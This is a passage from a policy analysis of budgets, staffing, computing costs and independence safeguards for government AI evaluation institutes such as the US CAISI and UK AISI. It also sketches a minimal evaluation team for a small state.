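The two institutes do somewhat different work. UK AISI also funds outside research, with more than £15 million in grants, while CAISI writes standards. Britain also gives its institute priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. That figure is the value of the programmes, not a yearly allowance. The access lets the institute run or retrain a large open-weight model without paying commercial prices.

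The EU's AI Office is harder to place on this scale because its headcount is a poor guide to how many models it could test. The European Commission counted more than 125 staff there in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and part of the office promotes AI research and adoption.

### What Congress has provided since

Congress had not passed any regular spending bills for 2027 when the fiscal year began on 1 October. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) describes a stopgap law that runs to 11 December and funds military construction largely at 2026 levels. If the same terms apply to NIST, CAISI's appropriation for those 72 days would be about $2 million, compared with $5.3 million under the White House request. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so the centre may have less money than it did a year ago.

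NIST may also have to repay part of CAISI's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for agencies' computer projects. Since February 2024 the fund has required agencies to repay at least half of most new awards, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). If that rule covers CAISI's loan, NIST owes at least $5 million, or half of the centre's annual appropriation.

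The bills for 2027 are not encouraging. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give NIST $1.1 billion and does not state CAISI's share. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), although the two totals may not cover the same items. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the House figure for NIST's research and measurement at $725 million, excluding community projects. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, the Senate committee had not said when it would debate its bills.

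Some bills would authorise larger sums. Authorisation allows Congress to provide money later but doesn't supply any. H.R. 9363, the bill to establish CAISI in law, would authorise $20 million a year. An earlier draft by the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, included $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

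Obernolte still thinks the centre needs close to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say what CAISI would require. Zoe Lofgren, the House science committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills from Obernolte's package had reached the House floor by 17 September, but that he hoped for a combined vote in December.

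### How IFP reaches $84 million

IFP's estimate is the most detailed public answer to Obernolte's question. It divides CAISI's work into four parts:

- bringing AI experts into government, $3.5 million;
- developing evaluations and standards, $24.6 million;
- monitoring AI progress and running evaluations, $13.7 million;
- sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry, $10.2 million.

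The four parts add up to $52 million. IFP sets contracting at 10 percent and computing at 8 percent of the cost of personnel and overhead, so that cost must be $84 million / 1.18, or $71.2 million. Removing the 10 percent for overhead leaves $64.7 million for personnel. Subtracting the $52 million leaves $12.7 million for managers and support staff.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Four areas of work | $52.0 million |
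| Management and support staff | $12.7 million |
| Overhead, 10% of personnel | $6.5 million |
| Contracting and grants, 10% of personnel and overhead | $7.1 million |
| Computing, 8% of personnel and overhead | $5.7 million |
| Total | $84.0 million |

The support figure is higher than IFP's method implies. IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, but $12.7 million would pay for about one for every four. IFP's stated ratios would give a total of $74 million to $79 million. Senior managers might explain the difference, and IFP calls $84 million an upper figure. The estimate may also count some overhead twice, since the $350,000 per person already includes running costs. IFP acknowledges that a single salary for everyone is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

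Some of this money is for hackathons, industry liaison and international standards work, not measurement. Without these, the two remaining parts cost $38.3 million, or about $62 million with the same proportion of extras. The $26 million centre would still run core tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, but it would have little capacity to advise the intelligence agencies or help industry respond to AI incidents. The White House request of $27 million would pay for roughly this level of work. The request predates the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

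IFP's comparison with Britain looks exaggerated. IFP claims that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of government spending as Britain does. British public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion a year and American federal spending roughly $7 trillion, so the equivalent would be about $355 million. IFP must have used a much narrower measure of British spending. Even the lower figure is more than four times the budget IFP proposes.

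### How long the tests last

IFP expects that CAISI's tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates". Engineers could then move from writing tests to running them. Such a long lifespan is doubtful, because models saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier in about 14 months.

The annual cost of a test depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose an agency maintains ten benchmarks at $5 million each, the price of a commissioned test in Krier and Wang's plan. Replacing them costs an average of $10 million a year if they last five years, but $33 million if they last 18 months, which is more than IFP allows for developing evaluations and standards together.

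This is probably too pessimistic, because an agency rarely has to replace everything. The software that runs a test, the marking rules and the harder questions can outlast the easy questions. Trials with human participants also age more slowly than question sets, since they measure how much a model helps people rather than how many answers it gets right. But the engineers who write tests would have to keep writing them, so CAISI could not count on moving them to running evaluations later. An annual budget of $84 million might still be enough at first but leave less room for new work in the third or fourth year than IFP expects.

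### Computing and the people who read the results

An eight percent share for computing is low but defensible if the agency tests models that others have trained. The Federation of American Scientists expects such testing to need millions of dollars a year in computing, compared with tens or hundreds of millions to train a large model from scratch.

But hard tests can quickly use up the $5.7 million budget. With an allowance of $300 per problem for each system, Adamczewski and Bloom's test of five AI systems on 68 unsolved mathematics problems could have cost up to $20,400 per system, or $102,000 in total. An agency that ran ten such tests on 20 models a year would spend up to $4.1 million. If it doubled the allowance, the cost could reach $8.2 million, which would exceed the budget.

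Most tests cost less than this, but the amount of text that models are allowed to work through has been growing. UK AISI now allows twenty times as much as before in some of its cyber tests. A sensible compromise is to run every model with the old limit, to keep results comparable, and only the strongest few with a much larger one, to find out the most they can do.

The limited centre would have less choice. Its computing budget of about $1.8 million would pay for ten expensive tests on eight models. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 alone compared five models.

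Reading the results can cost more than producing them. IFP points out that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty. The 2,700 transcripts that UK AISI searched for its 2025 report would take one person a year and a half to read at an hour each. At IFP's rates that is about $525,000, five times the maximum bill for the mathematics exercise. AI tools can do much of the first reading, but people still have to check the tools.

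### Why the best testers are hard to hire

Federal law limits what most American agencies can pay. The top salary on the general federal scale was $195,200 in 2025. Bonuses can raise pay by up to 25 percent, or 50 percent with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). But total pay cannot normally exceed $250,600, so an employee at the top of the scale can receive at most $55,400 in bonuses.

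AI companies pay far more. The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for their software engineers at over $500,000. The Federation of American Scientists says that people with new doctorates often get twice the federal ceiling, or about $390,000, and senior researchers at least five times the ceiling, or nearly $1 million. These figures describe people who chose industry, and they slightly exaggerate the gap because total compensation can include company shares that may later lose value.

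Some good candidates will accept lower pay. UK AISI's chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The US Tech Force, which places technical staff in federal agencies for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. This suggests that slow hiring and dull jobs deter people as well as low pay, though it does not show how many of those people could test a frontier model.

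A small number of higher salaries would help a lot. The America First Policy Institute suggests letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay rules, as the Pentagon already can. Paying 20 people $500,000 each instead of $195,200 would cost an extra $6.1 million a year, which is 7 percent of IFP's full budget and 61 percent of CAISI's current appropriation. The law is therefore the main obstacle for a well-funded centre, but money is just as much of a problem for CAISI at its current funding.

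### What each remedy does to independence

| Remedy | What it offers | Main risk to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Special pay | Permanent staff at closer to industry rates | Officials who grant exceptions could reward loyalty |
| Secondment from universities and nonprofits | Experts whose home institution may share the cost | The home institution may take money from AI companies |
| Secondment from companies, or part-time reservists | People with recent experience of frontier models | They expect to return to a company under test, or still work there |
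| FFRDC | Pay and hiring outside the federal rules | The laboratory relies on its government sponsor |
| NIST foundation | Private money for fellowships and joint projects | Donors may include companies under test |

Special pay is the best of these options for the people who run tests and judge results, because staff on special pay work only for the government. OPM would still have to approve many of the exceptions, and its head, Scott Kupor, helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force. A law that reserved a fixed number of posts for CAISI would leave less room for favouritism.

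University secondments are a good way to get a chemist or a statistician for a year. The part-time reserve is a much worse fit because its members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. That is reasonable for an engineer who repairs a benefits website, but not for someone who scores models made by their own employer or its rivals. Reserve members could still help write public tests or train permanent staff, provided they never saw private questions.

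The America First Policy Institute lists as one obstacle to recruitment the rules that may require experts to sell most of their stakes in technology companies. For a testing agency, those rules are worth keeping even if they deter some candidates, because a tester with $2 million of shares in a developer could lose more than a year's federal salary from one unfavorable report.

An FFRDC would avoid the federal pay scale, but its budget would still limit its salaries. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a small one would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Its example of a larger one is Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per employee to cover everything, including buildings and computers, so an AI laboratory with a similar budget per employee could not match industry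 salaries either. More convincingly, the federation argues that researchers value the freedom to publish, and that many have sought university posts at much lower pay.

The foundation would be a nonprofit that could accept gifts for NIST's work. Congress would have to create it by passing the EPIC Act. IFP wants it to support fellowships and partnerships while public money pays for CAISI's core work. That limit matters because a developer that paid for testers' fellowships would have influence over the people who assess its models. The foundation could publish its donors and refuse gifts from developers for anything connected with evaluation. The Federation of American Scientists also doubts that a foundation could sustain technical work on the scale required.

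IFP lists quicker sources of money inside the government. NIST's leaders could move funds from other research, although the 2026 spending deal requires approval from Congress for changes that create programmes or cut existing ones by more than 5 percent. Other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI. This would tie its work to real decisions, but a centre that depended on such sales would tend to test what its customers wanted, and might hesitate to tell the Pentagon that a model it favoured had failed.

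### A minimum programme for a small state

A country with a few million people cannot match UK AISI, but a team of eight would be enough to start: four engineers, two people who know the government's own systems, a statistician, and someone to take results to ministers. At IFP's American rates, the staff would cost $2.8 million a year. Overhead, contracting and computing, in IFP's proportions, would bring the total to about $3.6 million. Lower salaries would make it cheaper in most countries.

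The team could do several things without anyone's permission:

- run open-weight models on rented or public computers;
- repeat other institutes' public tests, to check their claims and its own set-up;
- test models in the national language, and on work such as tax letters and benefit claims;
- keep a small set of private questions about that work;
- read foreign evaluations and tell each ministry which results matter to it.

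The team should give priority to testing models on the country's language and local administration, because larger countries have little reason to test either. The computing budget of about $246,000 would pay for only one very expensive test on each of 12 models, so the team should mostly use cheap tests and leave the long simulated attacks to others.

An agency should share with other countries the work that is expensive, dangerous or dependent on access. This includes biological and cyber tests, trials with human participants, timing how long experts take on long tasks, and negotiating with developers over unreleased models. Two new benchmarks a year at $5 million each would cost one country $10 million. If the cost were split equally among ten members, the size of the existing international network, each would pay $1 million. A small state might pay less and contribute translations or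 a few specialists instead.

Each country will be tempted to let the others pay, as with any public good. The group could reduce that temptation by publishing the scores but letting only contributors choose subjects, request tests and inspect the questions. A small state that contributed would then have some control over tests it could not afford alone.

Sharing the questions also makes leaks more likely. If each of ten institutes had a 2 percent chance of leaking a test each year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 percent. The group could keep the full test at only two institutes and let the other members inspect a random sample there. That would lower the chance to about 4 percent. The two hosts should be in different countries so that no single government can cut off the results.

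The small state also needs a written agreement on how quickly it will hear about a dangerous model. If a host finds that a new model can break into a common type of hospital system, the eight-person team should learn this on the same day as the larger members, with enough detail to warn its own hospitals. A state that can afford only two or three people should assign them to handling these warnings before it runs any tests.
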